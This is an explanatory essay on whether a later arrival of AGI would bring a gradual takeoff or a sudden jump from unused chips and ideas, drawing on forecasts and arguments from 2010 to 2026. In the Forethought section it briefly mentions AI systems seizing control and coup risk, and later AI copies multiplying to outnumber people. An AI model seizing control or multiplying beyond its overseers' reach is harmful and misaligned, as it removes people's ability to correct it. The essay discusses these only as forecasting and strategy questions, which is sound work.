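# Gradual growth or overhang: what a few extra years before AGI would do to the pace of AI progress

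## What a slower path and an overhang are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, at least as well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are working towards it, and forecasters disagree, in some cases by decades, about when anyone will achieve it. Many people who fear AGI would like it to arrive late, because extra years give researchers time to find faults in weaker systems and governments time to write rules. Some of them also suspect that chips and research ideas could pile up unused during a delay, and that progress could then resume abruptly. Which effect is larger probably depends on why progress was slow in the first place, and people tend not to distinguish between the reasons when they talk about "slowing AI".

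### Timelines and takeoff

A timeline is the time from now until someone builds AGI. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. By these definitions, a timeline of any length could come with a fast or slow takeoff, though people often assume that a short timeline brings a fast takeoff and a long timeline a slow one.

Two invented histories, Early and Late, both start at the end of 2026. In Early, a company builds AGI at the end of 2028, but improvements come slowly after that, and AI systems only go far beyond human ability at the end of 2036. The timeline is two years and the takeoff is eight. In Late, nobody builds AGI until the end of 2036, and AI systems are far beyond human ability a year later. The timeline is ten years and the takeoff is one. The two histories reach far-beyond-human AI only a year apart, but people in Early have eight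 years, rather than one, to live with human-level systems and learn how they go wrong.

Forecasters also often use different endpoints for their timelines, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, mostly forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. That is well short of AGI. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord forecasts "transformative AI", by which he means systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the speed of scientific progress. That is arguably more than AGI. When two forecasts are several years apart, part of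 the difference may therefore come from their using different milestones.

### Effective compute, and the gap that makes an overhang

Training compute is the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. Developers get better models by using more of it, and also through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same ability with fewer calculations. Effective compute puts the two together:

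effective compute = spending × calculations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Training compute is spending multiplied by calculations per dollar. Algorithmic efficiency is measured relative to a base year, so a method that needs half the calculations to reach the same ability as the base year's method has an efficiency of 2. Because these quantities multiply, they are easier to track in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which add. A developer that spends ten times as much and uses an algorithm ten times as efficient gains two orders of magnitude.

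*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a model that first estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would require, then predicts when developers will reach that amount. The formula for effective compute treats money and ideas as interchangeable, which is only roughly true. If some ability depends on an idea that nobody has had, it's not clear that any amount of spending would make up for it.

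An overhang is ability that developers could add quickly because the ingredients already exist but are not in use. Measured in effective compute, it is a gap:

overhang, in orders of magnitude = log₁₀ (effective compute developers could use ÷ effective compute they do use)

Writers on the subject have never agreed on what "could" means here. In early 2023 the final training run of a leading language model cost about $40 million, while the biggest technology companies were worth around $1 trillion. The overhang was already more than four orders of magnitude if "could" covers everything those companies might conceivably have spent, but far smaller if it covers only what a developer could buy, install and run within a year or so. The stricter reading is the useful one for asking how sudden progress might be.

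Suppose governments deliberately slow AI progress by capping every training run at 10²⁷ calculations for four years. All the figures in this example are invented except the fall in hardware prices. Rob Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 podcast episode, that the cost of a given amount of compute fell by an average of about 30% a year over the past ten years. At that rate, a dollar would buy roughly four times as many calculations after four years.

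| | Start of the cap | Year four, in use | Year four, available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion | $0.25 billion | $10 billion |
| Calculations per dollar | 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Training compute | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁸ |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Effective compute | 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁹ |

By year four, developers could use about 130 times as much effective compute as they actually do, an overhang of 2.1 orders of magnitude. Roughly 1.6 orders of magnitude come from hardware, since developers could run forty times as many calculations, and 0.5 come from better methods that they have worked out but not yet used in a full-size run.

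This gap is smaller than the effective compute lost to the cap. Suppose that without a cap effective compute would have grown tenfold a year, reaching 10³¹. The capped developers are then 3.5 orders of magnitude behind where they would have been, but lifting the cap gives them quick access to only 2.1. The other 1.4 were lost because customers paid less for weaker models, chipmakers built fewer factories, and researchers never ran large experiments they might have learned from. Catch-up speed is how many years of ordinary progress developers make in each year after a restraint ends. If the developers in the example used up the whole overhang of 2.1 orders of magnitude in twelve months, their catch-up speed that year would be a little over two.

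### Hardware, algorithms and deployment

A hardware overhang is a stock of chips, or of money that could buy them, not yet used to train frontier models, the most capable models of their day. Something like a small overhang may have appeared in spring 2026, even though nobody had slowed down. Anthropic's Claude Mythos brought roughly six months of progress in three months on the company's internal capability index, and progress returned to its old rate over the next two months. Wiblin suspects that Anthropic had trained a new model from scratch, rumoured to be about five times the size of the previous one, and so got the gains from extra computing power all at once. He expects such jumps every year or two, whenever a company has enough new chips for another very large training run. He admits that two data points two months apart can't settle whether he is right.

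An algorithmic overhang consists of research ideas that nobody has yet applied in a full-size training run. In the example above, it was the difference between efficiencies of 3 and 10. It is much harder to observe than spare chips, because untested ideas have no price and companies keep their best ones secret.

A deployment overhang is the gap between what existing models can do and what people use them for. It doesn't fit the formula, because it can grow while training continues at full speed. 80,000 Hours, the nonprofit behind Wiblin's podcast, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who observed in 2025 that models were becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predicted, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predicted. Part of the gap exists because companies could spend more on running models than they do. Wiblin cites an analysis by Redwood Research,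 an AI safety group, which found that the cost of having a model complete a software task has stayed at around 3% of the cost of paying a person to do it. A company could therefore let a model work some thirty times longer on an important problem before a human became the cheaper option. That would bring a one-off improvement, though not always a large one, since extra working time has diminishing returns.

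### Four causes of a slower path

AI research may be hard at every stage, with each improvement taking more effort than the last. Progress would then be slow even though nobody is holding back and no particular ingredient is missing. An AI researcher told Wiblin that some work that took a year of their doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon, thanks to shared code and better tools. Loosely speaking, that is a 365-fold gain in productivity, yet it has only kept progress roughly steady over the decade. Anthropic's research staff has likewise grown from tens to thousands without a matching increase in the pace of progress. If this is the reason for the delay, there is little reason to expect a large overhang, because developers use new chips and ideas about as fast as they arrive.

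Money or chips may run short. The AI industry has grown partly by taking chips, electricity and engineers away from other uses, and 80,000 Hours estimates that by about 2032 there won't be much left to take. By then the next model could cost $1 trillion or even $10 trillion to train, and investors may refuse to pay. Chip factories can't expand quickly, because the stock of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year, according to Wiblin. A shortage of chips leaves no idle hardware, though ideas could still accumulate while researchers wait for machines to test them on. If money runs short while chips are in data centres doing other work, those chips could return to training if investors changed their minds.

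A key idea may be missing. Candidates include continual learning (a model's ability to keep picking up skills on the job, as a new employee does), learning from a handful of examples, and original insight. If today's methods stall without one of these while chip factories keep running, whoever then finds the idea can apply it at once to an enormous stock of computing power. The phrase "hardware overhang" comes from this scenario, and dates from a time when nobody knew whether the understanding or the computing power needed for AGI would come first. A missing idea is probably the cause of a slowdown most likely to lead to a sudden jump. It fits the definition of hardware overhang a little awkwardly, though, because developers might already have been using all their chips on frontier models, with methods that could not produce the missing ability.

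Finally, people may choose restraint. Mowshowitz notes that companies or governments could act together to limit how fast AI improves, which would lengthen timelines. They might pause development or pace it. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development without necessarily stopping it, and the AI Futures Project published one concrete scheme for this on 18 November 2026. Restraint is the only one of the four causes that a government or company can reverse by changing its mind, so people raise the overhang worry about it most often. A cap on training runs lets chips and ideas accumulate, whereas a limit on chip production leaves little hardware to accumulate.

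The causes will overlap. For instance, investors who see that progress depends on a missing idea may stop paying for chips, and a delay that began with the third cause would then continue because of the second.

### How the expected dates moved in 2025 and 2026

Forecasters have recently made large changes to their AGI timelines, moving them both earlier and later. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and then rapidly improve themselves. They chose 2027 because it was their most likely year for AGI, though their medians were already somewhat later.

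AGI forecasts moved later over the rest of 2025. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected strong AGI in July 2031 at the start of the year and in November 2033 by January 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. On 31 December 2025, a new version of the Kokotajlo group's model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), placed the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the version behind *AI 2027* had. The group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up AI research before that point.

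80,000 Hours gives reasons for the pessimism that fit two of the four causes fairly well. Companies had trained models on maths and coding problems, where a computer can check the answer, and had hoped the skill would carry over to less clearly defined tasks, such as organising an event. It mostly didn't, which looked like a missing idea. More than two-thirds of the improvement in these "reasoning" models seemed to come from giving them longer to work on each question. Nobody could repeat that increase at the same scale without far more chips, which looked like a supply problem.

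Around the turn of the year, programmers found that they could hand whole projects to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and forecasts moved earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Some of the shift came from measurement. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every four months rather than every five and a half. Another part of the shift came from his judgement of what an automated coder must be able to do. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he cut the length of task that he thinks an automated coder must handle, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. Other forecasters could look at the same data and keep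 the three-year requirement.

By July, Wiblin had shortened his timeline by about a year and now thought fully automated AI research in 2028 was plausible if current trends held. The Redwood analysis had also weakened one of the 2025 arguments by suggesting that longer working times were not making AI uneconomic after all. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that their timelines had shortened slightly.

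Forecasts moved most sharply in November. On the 5th, METR reported on eleven weeks that four of its researchers had spent inside Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models themselves. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't check the figure. On the 10th, the AI Futures Project titled its next update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems at a growing pace. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the new forecasts but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

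Ord is an exception to these swings. He argues for "broad timelines", the view that the evidence supports a very wide range of dates. In July 2026 his median for transformative AI was 2038, and his 80% range ran from about three years away to more than a hundred. He would not rule out its arrival within nine months. He also warns governments not to use the wide range as an excuse to plan for whichever date suits them.

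### Why a slower path is still possible

The November forecasts don't settle the question, because some recent evidence points the other way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the METR chart, and forecasts that build on it, with data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. On OpenAI's actual research work, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of the METR trend would predict, and he finds the gap widening. He thinks benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks because a computer can mark them.

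Naam's finding and METR's report could both be right. METR's estimate of a doubled pace rests on scores in well-specified tests at Anthropic, while Naam's data come from messy work at other companies. He uses little if any Anthropic data because the company hasn't released comparable figures. If both are right, progress would be much faster on well-specified problems than on the rest. It would then matter a lot how much AI research consists of well-specified problems, and nobody outside the companies seems to know.

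Small real-world trials are consistent with Naam's view. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI by giving it real businesses to run, put models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 within two months, and the shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three. New cafés run by people often fail too, and San Francisco rents are high, so this is weak evidence about the models' management skill. Still, Wiblin thinks these ventures and several benchmarks of untidy work show that models are improving but remain much worse at open-ended jobs than at coding. He says no existing test shows whether the gap is closing. If training on checkable problems helps only a little with uncheckable ones, something like the missing-idea path could follow even while coding scores rise quickly.

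A company that automated its research staff would still have to divide a limited number of chips among experiments. Wiblin thinks the overall pace of progress might only double, or might rise tenfold or twentyfold. He still sees a real chance of a takeoff that lasts until the mid-2030s, because the speedup could be at the low end of that range and because computing power will grow more slowly from around 2030, when the industry will already be taking a large share of the world's chips.

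## The case that extra years make progress more gradual

The drawn-out takeoff that Wiblin thinks possible could begin within a few years. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from Forethought, a group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, gives a more general reason to expect gradual change. It says that the longer AGI takes to arrive, the slower takeoff will probably be.

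The note is for people who want AI to go well and have to decide which timeline to plan for. It defines "leverage" as the good an effort would do if a particular timeline turned out to be real, regardless of how likely that timeline is. It compares three worlds, in which AI can do all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, better software pushes capabilities up rapidly, and people have little time to put human-level AI to work before far more capable systems exist. Progress after automation is probably slower in the 2035 world and slower still in the 2045 world, where people might be able to employ large amounts of human-level AI labour during the takeoff.

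Part of their advice depends on this difference. For example, one of the two authors puts the chance of a coup in a dominant United States at roughly 22%, 10% and 7% in the three worlds, partly because a slower takeoff offers some protection. They conclude that work to stop AI systems from seizing control does the most good on timelines of two to ten years, and that work on making the future better in other ways does the most good on longer ones. They say the numbers are shaky, and that making the estimates on a different day could have reversed one of the main comparisons. They argue that a late takeoff would be slower, but never estimate by how much. They give two short arguments for this, one about feedback loops and one about the difficulty of research. Both concern a path that is slow because AI research is hard, rather than because somebody chose to hold back.

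### Fast and slow feedback loops

AI systems could speed up their own improvement by finding better algorithms, designing better chips, or helping to produce more chips. Each is a feedback loop, because the improved AI would do the next round of work better. The loops run at different speeds. Developers can try a better training method on chips they already own, but a better chip design has to go through a factory first, and a new factory takes years to build. Forethought expects AI to take over the work in the faster loops earlier, which seems plausible because software research happens on computers, whereas chip production also needs a lot of physical work.

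If the software loop is strong enough to sustain itself, takeoff can begin as soon as AI can do software research, and it will be fast. If the loop is too weak, takeoff has to wait until AI can also design or make chips, and it then proceeds at the speed of those slower activities. A late takeoff is therefore more likely to be one that software could not drive alone.

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes a similar view in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*. She writes that people who expect a slow takeoff still think AI will improve AI at a growing pace, but only once machines can do the physical work across the whole AI supply chain. She adds that slower takeoffs probably go with longer timelines. But even on this view, she expects the world to become unrecognisable within years of AI automating science.

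The argument also works better for some late takeoffs than for others. If AI could do software research in 2030 and progress still stalled, a takeoff in 2045 would have to rely on chips. But Forethought dates its scenarios by when AI can do all AI research and development. If that happens only in 2045, the software loop may have yet to start, in which case it wouldn't have failed. By then, ordinary progress in robotics could have automated much of chip production, and all the loops might start at about the same time.

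The slow loops would also reinforce each other, and they can make a takeoff faster even if they are slow compared with software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled research in several sectors whose discoveries help one another, with economic growth paying for further research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research plus 5% automation elsewhere led to explosive growth within six years. The model that Lifland's group describes in *AI futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) leaves out automated chip design and chip production. Lifland thinks a year might be long enough for these to matter. Largely for this reason, he puts the probability of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years at 60%, compared with the model's 43%.

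### One number for the wait and the takeoff

Forethought also argues that if each improvement in AI is difficult, expensive or time-consuming to make, it takes longer both to reach AGI and to get from AGI to something far more capable.

Economists often summarise how hard ideas are to find with one number, r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. A high r means that ideas are easy to find. In a hypothetical example, human researchers double the total amount of research every year, and AGI requires ten more doublings of algorithmic efficiency, about a thousandfold improvement. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice a year and AGI arrives after five years. If r is 0.7, AGI arrives after about fourteen years.

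Now let AI take over the research, and assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research per day. Each further doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but the AI researchers are also working twice as fast. So

time for each doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

With r at 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the last but takes about 0.71 times as long, so progress accelerates. With r at 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes about 1.35 times as long, so progress slows. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time.

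To turn these ratios into dates, the table assumes that AI researchers start out doing ten times as much research a year as the humans did, on a fixed stock of chips.

| | r = 2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until AGI | 5 years | 14 years |
| First doubling after AI takes over | 15 days | 2 months |
| Each doubling compared with the previous one | 0.71 times as long | 1.35 times as long |
| Ten further doublings | 7 weeks | 9 years |

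In this simple model, the same number sets both the wait for AGI and the length of the takeoff, so a world that waits longer also has a much longer takeoff. The real difference would be less clear-cut. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* points out that a growing stock of chips could make research effort rise faster than the model allows, while a need for compute-heavy experiments could make progress accelerate less than the model predicts.

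*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts r at about 1, close to the dividing line, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs, such as staff and computing power for experiments, have both roughly tripled each year. But the growth estimates it collects vary a lot. Algorithms for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, may have improved by only 2.5 times a year even at the frontier, while an estimate for the whole training process is ten times a year. By the same calculation, these figures give an r of about 0.8 or about 2.1, which is nearly the whole range of the table.

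Research inputs are also getting harder to measure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and efficiency isn't growing faster to match, r is lower than they think.

The table's figures also depend on the assumption that better algorithms make AI proportionally better at research. Cunningham and colleagues tried to check this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. They calculate that AI progress would accelerate without any extra people or chips if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply a gain of only about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, although the gain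 has been increasing. The 9% figure may also be too high, because an earlier METR study found that people overestimate how much AI speeds up their work.

This is only modest evidence for a gradual takeoff, because the threshold isn't far away and the inputs are rough. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

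An acceleration could also begin and then run out. Suppose that training a model has two steps, each using half the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates the compute that step needs, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient, and further progress depends on the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, gives a less formal version of the same idea. It argues that as companies put more agents and compute onto a problem, they get more repetition and waste, so progress may look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

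The Kokotajlo group's model is the closest thing to a direct test of whether long timelines and slow takeoffs go together. The group ran it many times with different assumptions and calculated the ratio between successive doubling times for each run, counting only improvements in "research taste", which means skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. At their median settings, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In 17% of all runs the ratio is below 0.7, which is about as explosive as the left-hand column of the table. Early arrival and fast takeoff do go together in the model, since that share rises to 35% among the runs in which AI surpasses human programmers in 2027.

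It's hard to know how much weight this deserves. Some of the pattern arises naturally, because a setting that makes automation more powerful speeds up progress both before and after AGI. But the group also built in a correlation between fast improvement in coding and fast improvement in research taste. Someone who doubts that correlation would expect a weaker pattern. Kokotajlo wasn't sure it was right and said he wanted to think about it more.

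### Real-world testing as a speed limit

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has a more specific reason for expecting each improvement to be slow. He argues that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop, a claim he and Cotra debated in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025). An agent that books travel, for example, will run into situations its developers never anticipated. It can learn to handle them, but Narayanan thinks it will often have to learn inside real organisations while doing real tasks. Developers must wait for that experience to build up, and many customers won't want their holidays booked by an agent that is still learning.

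He thinks the consequences of errors matter as much as the supply of data. This would explain why he found OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes reports, more useful than agents that shop online, since a reader can ignore a bad paragraph but a wrong purchase costs money. At the time he saw no sign that more computing power alone could make agents reliable.

If Narayanan is right, the limit slows AI progress both before and after AGI. A long wait and a gradual takeoff would then have the same cause, as in Forethought's argument about difficulty. Narayanan also expects the effects on the rest of the world to spread gradually over decades, whatever happens inside AI companies.

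Cotra replied that companies might get around the limit by training AI on games, code and simulated tasks, then using it mainly for their own research. If what the AI learned in training carried over, it would need far less practice in the real world. In her example, a system that had made ten million attempts at video games would need only ten thousand real examples, instead of ten million, to become a lawyer. Companies would release just enough products to keep investors interested, and the public would see little of what was coming.

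The disagreement is largely about how well skills transfer from inexpensive practice to messy work, and they agreed fairly easily on what would count as evidence. Narayanan said it would count heavily against his view if someone developed an AI's skill at a real-world task, such as driving or planning a wedding, almost entirely in a laboratory. An agent that could shop reliably would also convince him, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. He would substantially change his views if AI companies began letting their own systems make decisions in many areas of the business, including moving significant sums of money.

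The evidence since then is mixed. Andon Labs' money-losing café and shop fit Narayanan's view, as do Naam's data from OpenAI, while METR's report of faster progress inside Anthropic fits Cotra's. Narayanan's limit is arguably weakest in algorithm research, because a system can test a new algorithm inside the data centre, where a failure doesn't harm customers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect this kind of unevenness across science, with AI speeding up mathematics and computer science far more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that improve algorithms from those that raise economic output, so in their models algorithms could improve at an accelerating rate while the wider economy changes slowly. The speed limit is therefore a better reason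 to expect gradual change in travel agencies and law firms than to expect a slow takeoff inside AI companies. The gap could close abruptly if the skills developed inside those companies turned out to transfer to the wider economy.

### When the delay has another cause

In the table, only difficulty affects the wait for AGI, so the length of the wait shows how fast takeoff will be. Suppose nobody knows whether r is 2 or 0.7, and eight years pass without AGI. If research ran at full speed throughout, r must be 0.7, because AGI would have arrived in year five if r were 2. People in year eight can then reasonably expect a slow takeoff.

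But if governments halted all AI research for five of those eight years, researchers would have had only three years to work, and r could still be either number. If r is 2, the pause doubles the wait for AGI, which arrives in year ten. Takeoff still takes seven weeks, even if nobody builds extra chips during the pause.

A shortage of money gives a similar result. If funding allows total research to double only every two years, AGI takes ten years with r at 2. AI researchers who again start at ten times the human pace would then need about fifteen weeks for the next ten doublings. That is longer than seven weeks, because the human pace they are multiplying is lower, but far less than nine years. A chip shortage supports gradualism somewhat better. AI researchers run on chips, so a shortage that continued after AGI would slow the takeoff as well as the approach to it.

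When one key idea is missing, the length of the wait mostly shows how hard that idea was to find, and improvements could come easily once somebody had it. Forethought's 2035 scenario allows for this but doesn't work out the consequences. In it, AI may have gone through a brief "winter" after today's methods reached their limits, or it may have progressed steadily at a slower pace. The steady version fits the argument about difficulty. But if a breakthrough ended a winter, it's not obvious why takeoff should be any slower than in 2027.

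*Gradual take off implies shorter timelines* shows the dependence on difficulty most clearly, though its main claim sounds like the reverse of Forethought's. If AGI requires the same total progress either way, a world on a gradual path is already closer to AGI and should reach it sooner. The essay also includes Sammy Martin's explanation of how people could consistently expect both a gradual takeoff and a long timeline, which is that they probably think each improvement is hard to make. Without that belief, a long wait gives little reason to expect a gradual takeoff.

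Some people even think that delay could make takeoff more sudden. Kokotajlo doubted his own model partly because a late takeoff might be extremely fast, with so much computing power accumulated by then. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that there may be less unused compute today than there will be after a jump in investment, an advance in chip technology or a ban on large training runs, in which case AGI built soon would arrive more gradually than AGI built later.

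## The case that extra years build up an overhang

In October 2010, Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, argued at a conference in Munich that an early AGI would probably transform the world more slowly and predictably than a late one. They were considering a path where progress is slow because a key idea is missing, while many people who worry about overhang today are thinking of deliberate restraint. Both paths could end in a jump, but they rest on different assumptions.

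### Software as the last missing piece

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines an argument that AI researchers had made in various forms since the 1980s. The argument was that computers more powerful than a human brain would be cheap within a few decades, and that somebody would probably write the software for human-level AI within two decades after that, so human-level AI would exist before 2060.

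Sandberg explains their doubts in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary he posted the day after the talk. People can have a fast computer without knowing how to make it think. Since 1970, computing capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable improvement in AI. Faster machines had helped in some areas, such as chess and computer vision, but better software often brought bigger gains. He suspected that adding researchers does little to speed up the arrival of important ideas. Ten thousand researchers working for one year probably couldn't achieve as much as a thousand working for ten, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

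The pace of progress once AGI arrives then depends on whether hardware or software was the last ingredient. If it was hardware, the first AGI will need about the largest computer its developers can afford. They will have no spare machines to run more copies, and AI will improve itself only about as fast as computers improve. If it was software, computers will have been getting cheaper for years after they were good enough, so developers could run many copies at once, or run them very fast, as soon as the program worked. Sandberg called this spare capacity a "hardware overhang". He concluded that people who are optimistic about software should expect an early, gentle takeoff, and that pessimists should expect a late, sharp one. He thought it was hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth.

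Forethought's 2026 note defends almost exactly that combination of a late and smooth takeoff. Sandberg imagined one great obstacle, after which more hardware would directly increase ability. But if improvements stay hard after AGI, as Forethought expects, a takeoff can be both late and smooth, so Sandberg's conclusion was probably too strong.

Even so, years of cheaper chips can remove some of the protection that difficulty gives.

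In the earlier table, ten further doublings of algorithmic efficiency took nine years in the hard-research world (r at 0.7) after AI took over research, assuming AI researchers started at ten times the human pace. If the last idea arrives some years after chips are good enough, and the cost of computing keeps falling by 30% a year in the meantime, developers could run many more AI researchers on the same budget. The next table shows how long the ten doublings would take if the work done rises either in proportion to the number of AI researchers or only with the square root of that number.

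| Years that chips waited for the idea | Extra calculations per dollar | Ten doublings, work in proportion | Ten doublings, work by square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 9 years | 9 years |
| 5 | 6 times | 18 months | 3.7 years |
| 10 | 35 times | 3 months | 18 months |

The overhang shortens the takeoff in both columns. If AI researchers work well in parallel, a ten-year wait makes the takeoff in the hard-research world almost as short as the seven weeks in the easy-research world. But Sandberg's remark about ten thousand researchers is a reason to prefer the square-root column, or something even slower, because whatever stopped a large human workforce from finding the idea sooner would probably slow a large AI workforce too.

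Salamon (2011), a colleague of Shulman's, offered a partial answer. Human brains run at a fixed speed, but software can think faster on faster hardware. A single AI researcher that thought fifty times as fast as a person would avoid some of the trouble of dividing work among fifty people, though it would still have to wait a month for a month-long experiment.

She also pointed out that software can be copied. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), an article in the philosophy journal *Think*, suggested that AIs copied across cheap hardware could quickly outnumber people and might think thousands or millions of times faster. A rough calculation shows how much hardware it would take to outnumber people. Chips that complete a training run of 10²⁷ calculations in 100 days perform about 1.2 × 10²⁰ calculations a second. If an AGI working at human speed needs 10¹⁵ a second, an assumption chosen only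 for illustration, the same chips could run about 120,000 copies as soon as training finished. With the fortyfold hardware overhang in the earlier example of a cap, developers could run nearly five million. Outnumbering eight billion people would take about 70,000 times the original stock of chips. An overhang of tens of times would therefore give developers a very large workforce, but still far fewer copies than there are people, unless AGI needed far fewer calculations than assumed here.

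### Bostrom's version and the doubts about it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) put the argument in a more general form. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group, summarises the relevant chapter, which contains this equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Takeoff is fast when optimisation power (the effort that people or machines put into improving a system) is high, when recalcitrance (the system's resistance to that effort) is low, or both. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be very low around human level. Somebody might find one last key idea when everything else was ready. A project might grow by orders of magnitude by buying more hardware. An AI that could read well might absorb the whole internet. He judged a takeoff of minutes to years more likely than one of decades, though he didn't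 rule out the slower kind.

Members of the reading group were sceptical, and later events have supported some of their objections. One asked why an AI that could read quickly wouldn't already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Language models did train on enormous amounts of text while they were still far below human ability in most respects. The same reader argued that if chips are cheap and useful, a project close to AGI should already be using a lot of them. In 2014 it was easier to imagine a small team building AGI with a brilliant idea and a few computers, but the companies closest to AGI in 2026 already spend billions of dollars on chips.

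Another reader replied that weaker systems might be unable to use the resources at all, because the correct algorithm might not work until it was complete. But this doesn't explain why ability should appear all at once. The group also noted that a single last insight seldom decides the outcome of a large project, and that an overhang gives only a one-off gain. Once developers have bought the spare chips, they need another source of progress.

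These objections are strongest when developers know how to use every ingredient and are free to do so. An overhang can build up only if their methods can't turn extra chips into the missing ability, or if somebody forbids them to try.

### When today's methods stall

Suppose larger language models keep getting better at coding but don't acquire continual learning. Companies keep buying chips because customers find the existing models useful, and the chips keep improving. Several years later, a small research group finds a method for continual learning. A company with a vast number of chips moves them from serving customers to training with the new method, and within months it has a system that might have taken years to develop on a steadier path.

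Several things could interrupt this story:

- Investors might have lost interest during the stall, in which case there would be fewer chips.
- The new method might not suit the old chips, whose designers had today's neural networks in mind.
- The new system might need practice in real workplaces, which is Narayanan's point, and more chips wouldn't give it much more of that.
- Its early versions might be worse than ordinary language models, and improve over several years in full view of everyone.

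The last possibility matters because a weak first version makes the arrival fairly gradual instead of sudden, even with a huge stock of chips in reserve. Developers would be reluctant to take chips away from profitable work for a method that hadn't yet shown much. But good results in small experiments could persuade them very quickly. Reasoning models, which improved partly through a new way of using existing chips, may be the closest real example.

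Sandberg worried that nobody would be ready for this kind of breakthrough. After years of disappointing results, few institutions would keep paying for protection against an event that seemed unlikely, and the first company to get there would have strong reasons to cut corners on safety. He considered deliberately slowing the improvement of computer chips, but questioned who would agree to it. He also considered bringing AI forward by working harder on the missing software or on brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a scanned brain on a computer. Emulation might arrive while hardware was still scarce, which would keep the takeoff slow. But if neuroscience turned out to be the obstacle, emulation would also come late, when there was already a lot of unused hardware.

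### OpenAI's preference for an early start

OpenAI's public reasoning later included the idea that an earlier AGI might be safer. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) said the company would release increasingly powerful systems so that people could adapt while the stakes were fairly low, and so that it would not have only one chance to get things right. The essay also sorts possible futures by short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff, and says that many people at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination. They expected coordination to be easier on short timelines, and takeoff to be slower "due to less of a compute overhang".

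This reasoning leaves out the cause of the delay. A long delay gives OpenAI's claim quite a lot of support if a training cap caused it, but little if hard research did, because hard research leaves few chips idle.

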